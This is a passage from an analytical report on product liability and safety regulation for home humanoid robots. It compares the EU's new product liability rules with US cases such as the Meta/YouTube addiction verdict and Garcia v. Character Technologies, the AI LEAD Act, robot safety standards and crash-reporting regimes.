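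Even if the maker argues that the parents should have been watching, their inattention should not reduce the four-year-old's compensation, on the wording of Article 13(2). That article allows a court to reduce compensation for the fault of the injured person or of someone for whom that person is responsible, and a child is not responsible for her parents. German law might still let the maker recover part of the money from them. The maker's liability would also not be reduced if a hacker had set off the arm through a security flaw that made the robot defective (Article 13(1)).

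The terms of sale can't reduce the child's claim either. Under Article 15, neither a contract nor national law may limit liability to the injured person. A cap like the one in NEO's pre-order terms, which limits 1X's liability to the deposit, would have no effect on a claim under the directive.

The claim would be less certain if a remote operator had moved the arm. The operator's connection to the robot is probably part of the product, but a tired operator's mistake looks more like a badly performed service, which the directive does not cover as such. The family could still sue for negligence under national law, but would normally have to prove that someone was at fault.

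A home robot might hurt nobody but fail to do the laundry, leaving wet clothes in the machine twice a week and sometimes stopping halfway up the stairs with an empty basket. The family loses time and most of what it paid for, but neither loss counts as damage under Article 6. The recitals separate a product's safety from its fitness for use, and only safety determines whether it is defective. Article 6 also excludes damage to the defective product itself, even if the robot breaks down for good.

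The family would have to rely on its contract and on EU sales law, which generally makes the seller responsible, for at least two years, for putting right goods that don't match the contract. The family's claim would then depend partly on what the seller promised about laundry. Product liability applies only if the failure damages something else. If a fault in the robot's grip tears a coat, the family can claim for the coat but not for the time it spent folding shirts itself.

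The fourteen-year-old's case is much harder. He talks to the robot for five hours a day and has stopped seeing his friends, and his parents believe its companion feature has made him dependent. The recitals describe psychological damage as something medically recognised and certified that affects a person's general health and could require treatment, and refer to the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. His heavy use and his parents' concern would not be enough to meet that description. A diagnosis of depression or an anxiety disorder would help the family's case more than a doctor's note saying only that he was too attached to the robot.

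The family would then have to show that the companion feature was defective. It could point to the needs of young users, which courts must consider under Article 7(2)(h), and to any design that discouraged the boy from leaving. The maker might reply that the robot's remarks are information, which is not a product under the directive. That argument seems weak if the complaint is about how the software responds when a child says goodbye, but no court has yet had the chance to rule on it under the new rules.

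Proving the cause may be even harder. A boy who is already depressed may turn to a robot because he finds other people exhausting, so his long conversations with it could be a result of his depression. The presumption for typical harms will help little until doctors and courts have seen more such cases. The presumption for difficult cases might help, but only if the family shows that the feature is a likely cause.

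Disclosure could make a large difference. If the maker had tested two versions of the robot's goodbyes and found that the one it kept made teenagers stay longer and sleep less, its records would support the claims about both defect and cause. A maker that tracked only minutes of conversation would have no record of harm, although a court might ask why it had not checked for any.

### What liability adds to a maker's incentives

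The hypothetical robot described earlier causes an average of $200 in injuries a year, but its maker loses at most 30 cents in service credits or business unless news of an accident spreads. If injured people recovered all of their losses, liability would cost the maker $200 a year on average, even if the accidents stayed out of the news.

Liability does nothing about the laundry, because ordinary stoppages injure nobody.

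Liability also does not always outweigh the drawbacks of caution. The cautious setting on the hypothetical robot halves the risk of injury but adds four protective stops a year.

| What the maker loses by stopping | Cost of four extra stops | Injury costs saved without liability | Injury costs saved with full liability | Does caution pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service credits for every stop | $400 | half a cent | about $100 | No |
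| Impatient customers | $240 | 15 cents | about $100 | No |
| Patient customers | $60 | 15 cents | about $100 | Only with liability |

Even full liability can't offset an uptime contract that charges the maker $100 for each protective stop. With patient customers, liability changes the maker's choice if injured people recover at least about 60% of their losses. They may well recover less, because some will never claim and national law decides how much a court awards for pain and suffering.

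A start-up may also run out of money to pay claims. The directive does not require makers to carry insurance, and Article 8(5) merely permits countries to compensate people when the responsible company is insolvent. A start-up with $3 million in the bank can fully compensate only one person with a $2 million injury, so the threat of a second claim gives it little more reason to be careful. Insurance would pay the victims and could restore some of the incentive to be careful if insurers charged more for riskier robots.

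### Objections from makers

The new rules will probably lead to more claims, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy, partly because they cover software and more kinds of damage. Makers may raise their prices or delay selling robots in Europe. But a robot that causes $200 of harm a year costs society that money whoever pays, and a price that includes the harm reflects the robot's full cost better than one that leaves injured families to pay for it. Higher prices and delays are a stronger objection to the rules if makers end up paying for harm that their robots did not cause.

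The presumptions make such mistakes more likely, since a maker may lose a case for being unable to explain its own AI. The directive limits this risk by requiring the claimant to show that a defect or causal link is likely, and by letting the maker reply. The company that wrote the software is also better placed to gather evidence than a family that can't inspect it. However, the limits may differ between countries. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that could make the presumption for difficult cases easier to use, according to Reed Smith, and it is unclear whether the directive allows this.

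Companies also worry about disclosure. Reed Smith warns that they could have to hand over messages to their in-house lawyers, which many member states do not protect. Courts must keep disclosure proportionate and can protect trade secrets, but engineers who fear a lawsuit may still avoid writing down their doubts. That would be bad for safety, and a maker without test records will also struggle to rebut a presumption.

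Article 11(1)(e) gives makers a defence if the defect could not have been discovered even with the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, whatever the maker itself knew. Countries may withdraw this defence, and Finland will continue to exclude it. The defence is of doubtful value to makers of learning robots, who can hardly claim that nobody could have known such a robot might do something unexpected.

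### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims in which the injured person has to prove fault. It would have eased evidence requirements, let courts request evidence from AI providers and presumed causation under certain conditions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. It could have helped people with harms that the product rules leave out. Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* (2025) gives the example of a job applicant who suffers discrimination by AI.

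The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to drop the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". The technology industry had been pushing for simpler rules, as IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* notes. The announcement followed a Paris summit where the American vice president, JD Vance, criticised European regulation, but Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) points out that the proposal was already in trouble. The withdrawal became official on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

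IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, argued that the directive would have led to fragmented rules across member states. But withdrawing the proposal leaves in place the existing differences between countries' rules on proving fault. A committee of the European Parliament made the better argument that the law was premature and unnecessary, according to the Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The new product rules already cover much of the physical harm that AI could do. Axel Voss, the member of parliament in charge of the proposal, disagreed and accused the Commission of "a Wild West approach that only benefits Big Tech", as quoted by the law firm Wiggin.

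The argument resumed in October 2026, when Socialist and Green members called for a new AI liability law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which the manufacturer has to pay. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, already provides a full set of rules. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission defended the withdrawal.

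The charger comparison is a poor argument for a new law on home robots, because the product rules already cover a robot that breaks a child's wrist. Van Sparrentak also demands that a liability law cover testing and development, where a gap is more plausible. Article 11(1)(a) exempts a maker that proves it had neither placed a product on the market nor put it into service. If a prototype injures someone during a trial in a volunteer's home, the maker could claim that exemption, and the volunteer might then have to prove fault without the help the withdrawn directive would have given.

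## American lawsuits over products designed to hold attention

A European court would have little guidance if the Munich family argued that a robot's hold over their fourteen-year-old was a defect. American courts have already heard similar claims about apps and chatbots, though none of these cases involved a robot. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing or running their platforms.

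American product liability is mostly state law, much of it made by judges, so the rules differ from state to state.

### How courts judge a design

A design defect is a danger in a product's design, and therefore in every unit made to that design. Most states use one of two tests for design defects, or a mixture of both. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if a safer design was available and worth its cost.

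Suppose an elbow sensor would add $40 to the cost of a robot and remove a 1 in 20,000 chance of a $2 million injury over the robot's life. The sensor prevents $100 of expected harm, so a robot without it fails the risk-utility test. If the sensor prevented only $20 of harm, the maker could leave it out.

The consumer-expectations test works best when people know what to expect, such as that a robot will not hit a child who walks past. Few people have settled expectations about how a companion robot should respond when a child wants to go to bed. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), California's Supreme Court let injured people use either this test or a risk-benefit test. Under the risk-benefit test, once they show that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Many other states require the injured person to identify a reasonable alternative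 design. For a robot that pleads with children to stay, one alternative is a plain goodbye, which costs almost nothing to program. The maker would lose some engagement, but a court would probably give that little weight unless users also lost something they valued.

### Broken promises and fine print

Tort law, which covers wrongful harm outside contracts, rarely compensates the owner of a product that merely fails to work. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the US Supreme Court held under maritime law that the maker of a defective ship turbine was not liable in tort for damage to the turbine itself. Most states have a similar rule. The owner of a humanoid robot that never learns to fold shirts must therefore rely on the warranty, much as in Europe.

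Sellers have wide freedom to limit what they owe for such failures, but much less for injuries. Nearly every state has adopted section 2-719(3) of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales. Under that section, a limit on consequential damages for personal injury from consumer goods is "prima facie unconscionable", so a court will refuse to enforce it unless the seller can justify it. If NEO's terms of sale repeated the cap in 1X's pre-order terms, a court would probably not enforce the cap against a buyer with a fractured skull, but might well enforce it against one who had paid a laundry service for a month.

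A seller's terms can also require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator. Federal law generally makes courts enforce these clauses, and since *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) companies have been able to use them to stop customers from suing as a group. Arbitration avoids a jury and usually keeps the evidence out of public view, which helps a maker that has reason to keep accidents quiet. In principle, it doesn't reduce what the maker owes. A visitor or a child who never accepted the terms may still be able to sue in court.

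### The trial of Meta and YouTube

K.G.M., a woman known in court by her initials, sued in July 2023. According to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026), she claimed that the platforms' design had made her use them compulsively. She was 20 by the time of the trial and said that her childhood addiction had worsened her mental health problems. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, settled with her before the trial began.

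Her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay, which starts the next video without the viewer choosing it. They avoided blaming particular videos or posts because federal law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users publish.

The plaintiffs also had to prove carelessness, because Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the California lawsuits, had rejected the strict product liability claims and let the negligence claims continue in Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023). The trial therefore did not settle whether an app can be a defective product.

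The companies' own documents were important evidence. Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* describes several that lawyers presented at a hearing before the trial. YouTube staff had acknowledged that people who watch videos for a quick lift in mood can become addicted. Meta's documents linked beauty filters to worse body dissatisfaction, and TikTok's described a "slot machine effect". Snap's connected compulsive use with "streaks", which count how many days in a row two users have exchanged messages. At the trial, jurors saw emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, aimed to increase time spent on the app by double-digit percentages. Zuckerberg testified that Meta had since changed its approach.

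Huamani and Ortutay report in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial* that the jury deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days. On Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube, jurors answered yes to every question, finding that YouTube had been negligent in its design or operation, knew or should have known of the danger to minors, and failed to warn them. They also found that both the negligence and the failure to warn were substantial factors in harming K.G.M. Good Morning America (2026) reported that ten of the twelve jurors sided with her on every question, one more than California requires.

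The jury awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta and the rest from YouTube. It then added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, according to the Daily Journal's *Punitive damages awarded after Meta, YouTube negligence verdict* (2026). In all, Meta owes $4.2 million and YouTube $1.8 million.

In June, Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Both companies filed notices of appeal in July, as ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports. The appeals are likely to take many months.

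### Settlements since the verdict

K.G.M.'s is still the only one of the Los Angeles cases to reach a jury verdict. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) describes what happened to most of the others.

| Case | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The next two teenagers due for test trials | Each settled or dropped the claims |
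| The first school district due for trial | Settled with all the companies |
| Nearly every US state and territory against Meta | Meta settled in August for up to $18 billion and agreed to change Facebook and Instagram for teenagers |
| S.J. and K.D.B., two teenagers in the second Los Angeles trial | Settled with all four companies |

Snap was the last company to settle with S.J. and K.D.B., on 2 November (CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial* (2026)). It settled during jury selection, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*.

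A settlement doesn't establish that a product was harmful, since a company may pay to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial. But in June a federal judge rejected Meta's attempt to stop the states' lawsuit before trial (California Attorney General's *Ahead of Meta Trial, Attorney General Bonta Secures Critical Win* (2026)). In August Kuhl rejected a similar attempt in a later case and let negligence claims go ahead, according to MLex's *Meta denied judgment against claims in California social media addiction case* (2026).

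New Mexico sued Meta separately. The day before K.G.M.'s verdict, a jury in that case found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children, and ordered it to pay $375 million. New Mexico's case overlaps with K.G.M.'s but depends less on whether the apps were addictive.

### The Character.AI case

Companion chatbots resemble home robots more than video feeds do. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued its maker, Character Technologies, the company's founders, and Google. She argued that the company had designed its chatbots to seem human and had not protected children from them.

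In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go ahead. She treated the company's chatbot app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

The ruling helps later claimants less than some news reports implied. Conway decided only whether Garcia's allegations, if true, could support a lawsuit, not whether the app was defective or had caused Setzer's death. Her decision does not bind other courts. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, before any jury or appeals court had considered the case.

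### Section 230, free speech and causation

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. Meta and YouTube argued that it protected them from K.G.M.'s claims because any harm came from things she had watched. Kuhl sent the case to trial in Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025). She wrote that Meta could make that argument to the jury, but she refused to grant immunity simply because content was one of the causes. Claims Journal's *Social Media Giants Must Stand Trial on Addiction Claims* (2025) reports that she thought a jury could consider whether a feature such as infinite scroll, a feed with no end, had itself done harm.

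Critics reply that the feature and the content can't be separated. Nobody would scroll for hours through dull content, so the harm has to depend partly on what the feed shows. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) calls Meta a terrible company but warns its opponents to consider what they are supporting. Kuhl repeatedly told the jurors to ignore content, according to Insurance Journal (2026), but it is hard to know whether they could.

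Judges also disagree about which design claims Section 230 bars. In November 2023 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal lawsuits, held that it barred claims about endless feeds and about algorithms that promote addictive use. She allowed claims about weak parental controls and claims that the companies should have warned users. Plaintiffs could therefore base a claim on a feature in a California state court but not in a federal court nearby. An appeals court may well have to resolve the disagreement.

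The companies also argued that the First Amendment protects a publisher's ability to carry lawful speech. Judge Kuhl rejected this defence after the trial, finding substantial evidence that Meta's design features had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared", as quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a platform expresses itself when it selects posts according to its own standards. It left open whether this applies to a feed that responds only to users' behaviour.

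Causation is hard to prove for the same reason as in the Munich boy's case, and because most unhappy teenagers have other troubles. Claimants have to show that a product can cause this kind of harm and that it did so in their case. Kuhl let the plaintiffs' experts testify on the first question in September 2025 (Mekelburg, 2025, *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm*). On the second, K.G.M. had to show that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her harm, but she did not have to rule out every other cause. School districts made a similar argument in federal court (Lieff Cabraser, 2025, *Plaintiffs’ Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment*). The substantial-factor standard is reasonable when several causes combine, but it leaves jurors a lot of room for judgement, and two of the twelve in K.G.M.'s case were not persuaded.

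### What would apply to a robot

A home humanoid is plainly a product, so an injured family would avoid the dispute over product status that limited K.G.M. to negligence. If a robot's arm breaks a child's wrist, the family can sue for a design defect without proving that the maker was careless, and the social media cases do not strengthen that claim.

Section 230 and free speech defences matter more when a robot harms someone by holding their attention. Section 230 would probably protect its maker less than it protects Meta, because it covers information from someone else, and a robot's remarks usually come from the maker's own software. The Echo that suggested touching a coin to a plug is a harder case, because Alexa had found that dare on another company's website. Free speech also looks like a weaker defence when a robot acts without words, such as by blocking the door when its owner tries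 to leave. A spoken plea to stay is closer to the output that Conway declined to classify.

Causation would be much harder to prove for home robots than for social media. Experts on social media could draw on years of research involving large numbers of teenagers, while few children have lived with a companion robot for long. De Freitas and colleagues showed in their farewell experiments that certain replies keep adults talking, but they did not show that those replies make anyone ill. An adult's claim would face another obstacle, since the jury in K.G.M.'s case was asked about danger to minors. An adult, such as a lonely 80-year-old who talks to ElliQ all day, can also say that she likes doing so.

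### When a target becomes evidence

It is legal for a company to want customers to use its product more. A target for minutes of conversation becomes a legal risk for a maker when a lawyer can present it alongside a warning from the maker's own staff, because together they show that the company meant to hold people's attention and knew what might happen to them.

Such documents can also increase the damages a company owes if it loses. Half of K.G.M.'s $6 million award was punitive, and Kuhl upheld that half partly because the way Meta ran Instagram showed a willful and conscious disregard for children's safety, according to *Court Upholds Historic $6M Verdict Against Meta and Google*, a summary by Social Media Victims Law Center, whose lawyers were on K.G.M.'s side.

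Reliability targets carry the same risk. If a warehouse supplier told its engineers to reduce protective stops because the stops were costing too much in service credits, and a robot then crushed someone's hand, the trial would probably focus on that instruction.

A maker can respond by dropping harmful features, or by not checking whether its features are harmful. Suppose a maker thinks there is an even chance that its robot's clingy goodbyes damage teenagers' health, and that removing them would cost it $2 million in profit. If the goodbyes are harmful, the maker expects to pay $1 million in damages if it never checked, and $3 million if it checked and kept them anyway.

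The maker's expected cost is $500,000 without a study and $1 million with one, because there is an even chance that the study would find harm and the maker would give up the $2 million. The maker is therefore better off not doing the study, even if the harm to teenagers would come to $5 million.

The law reduces this incentive by holding companies responsible for what they should have known, which was part of what K.G.M.'s jury had to decide. If the maker in the example had to pay $3 million whether or not it had checked, staying ignorant would cost it $1.5 million on average, and it would gain from any study that cost less than $500,000. But punitive damages usually require proof that a company knew of the danger, so a company can still benefit from not knowing. Unlike the maker in the example, real makers might also find that a study clears their product, which would help them in court.

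### Does liability make products safer?

Supporters of these lawsuits expect them to change how companies design products. The Tech Justice Law Project (2025), an advocacy group, says that strong product liability law makes companies consider safety throughout development. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, specialists in the economics of law, had questioned that assumption in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010).

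Polinsky and Shavell argued that makers of widely sold products already have good reasons to make them safe, because customers avoid products with a bad reputation and regulators ban or recall dangerous ones. They also pointed out that injured people often have insurance that covers much of their loss, and estimated that getting one dollar to an injured person through liability costs about another dollar in legal and administrative expenses. The few studies they found, on small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine, did not show that lawsuits had made the products safer.

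Those legal expenses can cancel the benefit of full liability, as they do for the hypothetical robot that causes $200 of injuries a year. If full liability leads its maker to choose the cautious setting, injuries fall by $100 and households lose about $4 to extra stops, for a gain of $96. But paying people for the remaining $100 of injuries takes about $100 in legal expenses. If injured people recovered only 60% of their losses, which is about enough for a maker with patient customers to choose the cautious setting, legal expenses would be $60 and the net gain would be $36.

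In *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010), John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied that evidence from so few products could not support such a broad conclusion, and that lawsuits fill gaps left by markets and regulators. They also objected to judging liability only by its effect on accidents. In their view, liability gives injured people a right to hold a company answerable for wronging them, and that right has value even if it prevents no accidents.

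Polinsky and Shavell's argument about deterrence is weaker for home robots than for cars. It relies on customers learning about dangers and on regulators, but Ecovacs' profits rose after hackers took over its vacuums, and regulators have had little time to write rules for humanoids. Few households own a humanoid yet, so it is not a widely sold product with a known safety record. Lawsuits can supply some of the missing information. Kuhl let lawyers show the platforms' internal documents in court over the companies' objections, for example, but much less comes out through settlements and arbitration.

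The recent cases give some support to the idea that liability changes designs. Character Technologies barred under-18s from open-ended chats with its characters in November 2025, while Garcia's lawsuit was pending, and Meta agreed to change its apps in its deal with the states. However, regulators and legislators were also putting pressure on Character Technologies. Meta's deal resolved lawsuits by governments, and Polinsky and Shavell could fairly count such lawsuits as a form of regulation.

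The size of the threat also depends on the company. A $4.2 million verdict could bankrupt a robot start-up. Meta can easily afford one, though a thousand would cost it $4.2 billion.

### The AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in Congress in September 2025, would create a national version of these claims. It would let people sue AI developers in federal court over careless design, missing warnings, broken express promises and unreasonably dangerous defects. It would cover robots because its definition of an AI system includes software built into hardware, according to the sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*.

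For design defects, the U.S. Senate bill *S. 2937* (2025) mostly adopts the stricter version of the risk-utility test, which requires the injured person to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. This proof isn't required if the design is "manifestly unreasonable", but the law firm Leake Andersson points out in *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* that the bill doesn't define the term. The bill would also let a court infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects ordinarily cause, which would help a family that can't inspect the robot's software.

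Two other provisions would help a family like the one in Munich. According to PRIA's *AI LEAD Act*, harm includes mental distress, so a teenager might not need the medical diagnosis that European law expects. Courts would also presume that a danger is not obvious to anyone under 18, which would make it harder for a maker to excuse a missing warning.

The bill is less clear about updates. Its test is whether the product was defective "at the time of sale or distribution", and a maker could argue that a robot sold without a defect in 2027 does not become defective because of an update in 2029. A court might answer that sending the update was itself a distribution. The European directive settles this by making the maker responsible for updates within its control.

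The bill would also bar terms that waive a customer's rights, rule out a forum or unreasonably limit liability. That appears to cover arbitration clauses, but the bill doesn't mention arbitration, and the Supreme Court has usually required explicit wording before letting another law override the Federal Arbitration Act. The bill's liability provisions also don't remove Section 230, so companies could still raise it as a defense.

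The AI LEAD Act has not become law. It has gained cosponsors from both parties, but the Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced, and AIP's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* records no action since. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and Durbin is retiring, so another senator would have to reintroduce it.

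Lori Trahan, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, proposed the CLAIM Act in October 2026 to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, have a separate bill on hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Hawley said of AI agents that "at the end of the day, they're a product", and the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable. But *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the panel were more concerned with competition from China.

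## Proposals to hold makers to measured outcomes

A family can sue only after a robot has hurt someone. Regulators and standards bodies make rules that apply before a robot goes on sale, and most of these concern its design or the procedures its maker follows. Outcome-based accountability would instead hold the maker responsible for measured results, such as injuries per robot-hour. For example, rather than require an emergency stop button, a regulator would let the maker decide whether to fit one and penalise the maker if its robots hurt too many people.

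### Safety standards and the Machinery Regulation

ISO 13482, from the International Organization for Standardization, is the main international safety standard for robots that work around people outside factories. Under the 2014 edition, a maker has to identify hazards such as collisions, falls and bad decisions by the robot, then reduce each one through design, through protective functions such as speed limits or, failing those, through instructions. A new edition, now in final draft, covers service robots in homes and businesses and bases its requirements on how robots and people come into physical contact. It was still awaiting final approval in September, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026).

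The usual way to make a machine safe is to cut its power, but a humanoid needs power to keep its balance and can fall on someone without it. IEEE (2025), an engineers' association, points out that most robot standards assume the machine is fixed in place or stable when still. ISO is writing a standard for robots that must balance, ISO 25785-1, but it covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. ISO's summary of the draft refers readers to ISO 13482 for household robots. Work on the new standard began in July 2025 and should take three years, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, so even factories may not have it until mid-2028.

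The American testing company UL has a standard for service, communication, education and entertainment robots, UL 3300. When UL (2020) introduced the first version, it listed the robot's movement, fire, electric shock, the kinds of people who use it and its surroundings among the things to evaluate. The current edition, UL's *Service, Communication, Information, Education and Entertainment Robots* (2025), excludes robot vacuums and toys, which have their own standards, and robots meant to treat, steady or move people at home. A humanoid that unloads the dishwasher might therefore be covered, but not if its maker also intends it to help people out of chairs. PolicyRisk's *UL LLC Levels Up* reports that OSHA has recognised UL 3300 for certifying workplace robots since the end of 2025.

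Makers can generally ignore these standards unless a law or a customer requires them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, is binding. It applies from 20 January 2027, six weeks after the new product liability rules, and several of its requirements matter for humanoids:

- The maker must remove hazards through design where it can, then add protection against those that remain, and only then rely on warnings.
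- A robot that learns must not act beyond its defined task and space.
- The robot must not drop or throw what it is holding, and losing a wireless connection must not make it dangerous.
- Safety software that makes decisions must record data about them, which the maker has to keep for a year in case the authorities ask.

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* explains that if a robot uses self-evolving machine learning for a safety function, an independent body must assess that part. The regulation also requires makers to avoid designs that make operators concentrate on monitoring the machine for long periods.

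However, the regulation may not cover a home humanoid. Article 2 excludes household appliances that already fall under EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot vacuum is plainly a household appliance, and the maker of a housework humanoid could argue that its robot is one too. The radio equipment rules also require products to be safe, but they were not written for robots that learn.

Some of the regulation's requirements are worded as results, for instance that a fault in the control system must not create a hazard. Makers show that they meet these requirements through risk assessments, tests and documents before the sale, and don't have to publish how many people their robots injure afterwards. Checks before the sale protect even the first family to buy a robot, but do less about dangers that no committee foresaw.

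### Payment, reporting, limits and insurance

Four proposals would make a maker's success depend more on what its robots do in use. Compulsory insurance began as a proposal about robots in general, and the other three come from other industries.

Payment tied to completed tasks comes from business contracts. Vecna has offered it to warehouses since 2023, and Intercom, which sells customer-service software, charges 99 cents for each enquiry its AI resolves. A home robot's maker might earn $2 for each load of laundry the robot washes, dries and folds. The family can check the result, and the maker earns nothing if the load is unfinished. But like a warehouse throughput guarantee, payment by task discourages protective stops, so it needs a separate safety rule.

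Injuries per robot-hour is adapted from measures used in workplaces and aviation. OSHA's formula gives injuries per 200,000 hours worked, roughly a year's work for 100 people, and American air accident investigators publish accidents per 100,000 flight hours. No regulator publishes a comparable rate for home robots. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires member states to send the European Commission data on accidents and "close calls" every five years, for the riskiest categories of machinery and any others they are concerned about. These data could reveal a dangerous type of robot, but five years is a long time to wait, and the regulation doesn't require them to report how many hours the machines ran.

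Aviation already has legal limits on failure rates. American and European authorities require catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be extremely improbable, which their guidance puts at about one in a billion flight hours. EU rules from 2022 on approving fully automated vehicles give a guide figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation. A limit for home robots would have to distinguish a dropped sock from a dropped pan of boiling water. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, note that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time will make 100 mistakes a day. Nearly all of them might be harmless. A limit that counted every interruption as a failure would also penalise protective stops, as some uptime clauses do, but a limit on injuries would not.

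The European Parliament proposed compulsory insurance for robots in a 2017 resolution on civil law and robotics. It compared the idea to car insurance and suggested a fund to compensate people hurt by uninsured robots. The EU's new product liability rules require neither. Basing the premium on a maker's record would adapt a practice from American workers' compensation, in which an employer with more claims than similar firms usually pays more.

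### Crash reports for automated cars

NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, has collected crash reports from named carmakers and operators since 2021 under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the closest working precedent for public injury reporting. These companies must report a crash if an automated driving system was on at any time in the previous 30 seconds and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, struck a pedestrian or cyclist, set off an air bag, required a tow or caused property damage above a set threshold. The list is shorter for driver-assistance systems, which need an attentive driver. The 30-second window stops a company from leaving out a crash because its software handed back control just before the impact. A similar rule for home robots should cover injuries that happen just after the robot has stopped or an operator has taken over.

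NHTSA reduced its crash-reporting requirements in 2025. Companies now have five days to report the most severe crashes and can report the rest monthly. They no longer have to file in months with nothing to report, and they have to report a minor crash of a self-driving car only if the property damage exceeds a threshold.

The order has revealed problems that NHTSA might otherwise have missed. By May 2022, NHTSA (2022) had received reports of 130 crashes of vehicles equipped with automated driving systems, one of which led to a software recall. The order also gives the agency grounds to punish companies that hide information. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi struck her, stopped and then pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging,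 and the company later paid a $1.5 million penalty.

Raw crash counts don't show whether one company's driver-assistance system is more dangerous than another's. Tesla accounted for 273 crashes, or 69.6%, in the first set of data, according to Streetsblog USA (2022). But NHTSA doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they have or how far these travel, so it can't calculate crash rates. It also warns that a company whose cars automatically send back crash data may report more crashes than one that has to wait for a customer to call.

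Suppose one maker has 50,000 home robots and reports ten serious injuries in a year, while another has 2,000 and reports two. If every robot works two hours a day, the first maker's robots cause 0.27 serious injuries per million hours and the second's cause 1.37. The second maker's injury rate is five times as high, even though it reported fewer injuries.

Injury rates per hour can also mislead, depending on which hours the maker counts. If it counts all 24 hours of the day when its robot works for only two, the rate falls to a twelfth of its true value. Hours spent vacuuming an empty house are weak evidence of how safe the robot is around children. A useful report would therefore count the hours the robot works with people nearby, and list separately those when an operator was in control. The maker would have to observe households more closely to do this, and many families would dislike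 that.

Makers of home robots in the United States must already report hazards to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which oversees most household products. This duty and the one under the Machinery Regulation both differ from NHTSA's order in several ways.

| | NHTSA's order | Duty to report to the CPSC | EU Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Named carmakers and operators | Makers, importers, distributors and retailers | Makers and importers |
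| What triggers a report | A crash of a certain severity, whoever caused it | Information suggesting a serious defect or an unreasonable risk of serious injury | A machine that breaks the rules and presents a risk |
| Deadline | Five days or monthly | 24 hours | Immediately |
| Public access | Yes, with some details withheld | Usually only after a recall | Not routine |
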